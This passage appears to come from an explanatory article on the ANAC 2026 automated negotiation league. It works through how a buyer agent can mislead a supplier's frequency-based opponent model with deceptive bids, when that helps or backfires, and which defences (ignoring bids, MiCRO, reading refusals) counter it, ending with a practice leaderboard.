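The buyer really cares most about price and least about the warranty. An honest buyer might start with its three best deals in order: low/fast/long, low/fast/short and low/slow/long. A deceptive buyer could insist on the long warranty from the start, with low/fast/long, low/slow/long and middle/fast/long. If the supplier uses the simple frequency model described earlier, it gets these estimates:

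| | Honest buyer | Deceptive buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weight of price | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Estimated weight of delivery | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Estimated weight of the warranty | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation over the twelve deals | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Converted to the league's scale | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The deceptive bids reverse the importance of price and the warranty in the supplier's model of the buyer. They also carry little risk for the buyer, who would get a utility of at least 0.7 if the supplier accepted any of them.

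But the buyer gains little from the extra point. If its own estimate of the supplier scores 0.90, its share rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. The supplier's model has the wrong weights but still correctly represents the buyer as preferring a low price, fast delivery and a long warranty, which is enough to put most of the deals in the right order.

Misleading the supplier can even make the final deal worse for the buyer. Suppose the supplier will accept a deal worth 0.5 to itself, and both low/fast/short and high/slow/long meet that threshold. Like many agents, it offers the one its model rates higher for the buyer. After the three deceptive bids, it still chooses low/fast/short, which is worth 0.9 to the buyer. If the buyer repeats low/slow/long as a fourth bid, the model's estimates become 0.55 for low/fast/short and 0.69 for high/slow/long. The supplier then offers high/slow/long, which is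 worth only 0.1 to the buyer. The buyer can refuse, but it no longer benefits from the supplier's search for a deal the buyer would like.

The lie works better on an opponent that uses its model to decide how much to ask for. Nice Tit for Tat, for example, aims for its estimate of the Nash point. If a supplier of this kind estimated that the buyer had the same weights as its own, it would treat every gain for one side as an equal loss for the other, and would aim for 0.5 instead of 0.8. In the running example, the fixed-pie lie therefore helps the buyer against a person or program that aims for a fair split, and helps much less against one that considers only its own utility.

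### Counter-measures and results

An agent can protect itself from deception by ignoring the opponent's bids when it estimates the opponent's preferences. The third sample agent in ANAC's tutorial does this by assuming that the opponent's preferences are the opposite of its own. In the running example, this assumption would give the supplier a slightly less accurate estimate than the fooled frequency model does. Its rank correlation with the buyer's true preferences is 0.52, compared with 0.59 for the frequency model.

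An opponent also cannot influence MiCRO's bids by faking preferences, because MiCRO only counts new offers. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report a proof that it is optimal among a class of "consistent" strategies under conditions that usually hold in ANAC. In the 2026 league, however, an agent without an opponent model got no share of the extra point. To compete for that point, a designer could add a model that estimates the opponent's preferences but does not affect the bids. MiCRO reveals a lot about its own preferences, because it bids in order from its best offer down, just as the honest buyer does.

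An opponent's refusals are also evidence of its preferences. If the deceptive buyer insists on a long warranty but then turns down high/slow/long, the warranty probably matters less to it than it pretended. Frequency models miss this evidence because they count only the bids an opponent makes.

The last practice leaderboard ANAC published before the league's final covers 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020, while the default agent scored 1,245. The ranking is a poor guide to the final, since Snake was not among the 32 agents listed for the official competition. It also combines both parts of the score, so an agent could rank high through good deals, accurate reading of opponents or successful deception.

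Agents met the same opponents several times, but the rules did not let them store anything between negotiations. They therefore could not use a common defence against liars, remembering who had misled them, and an agent could repeat a trick on the same opponent at their next meeting.
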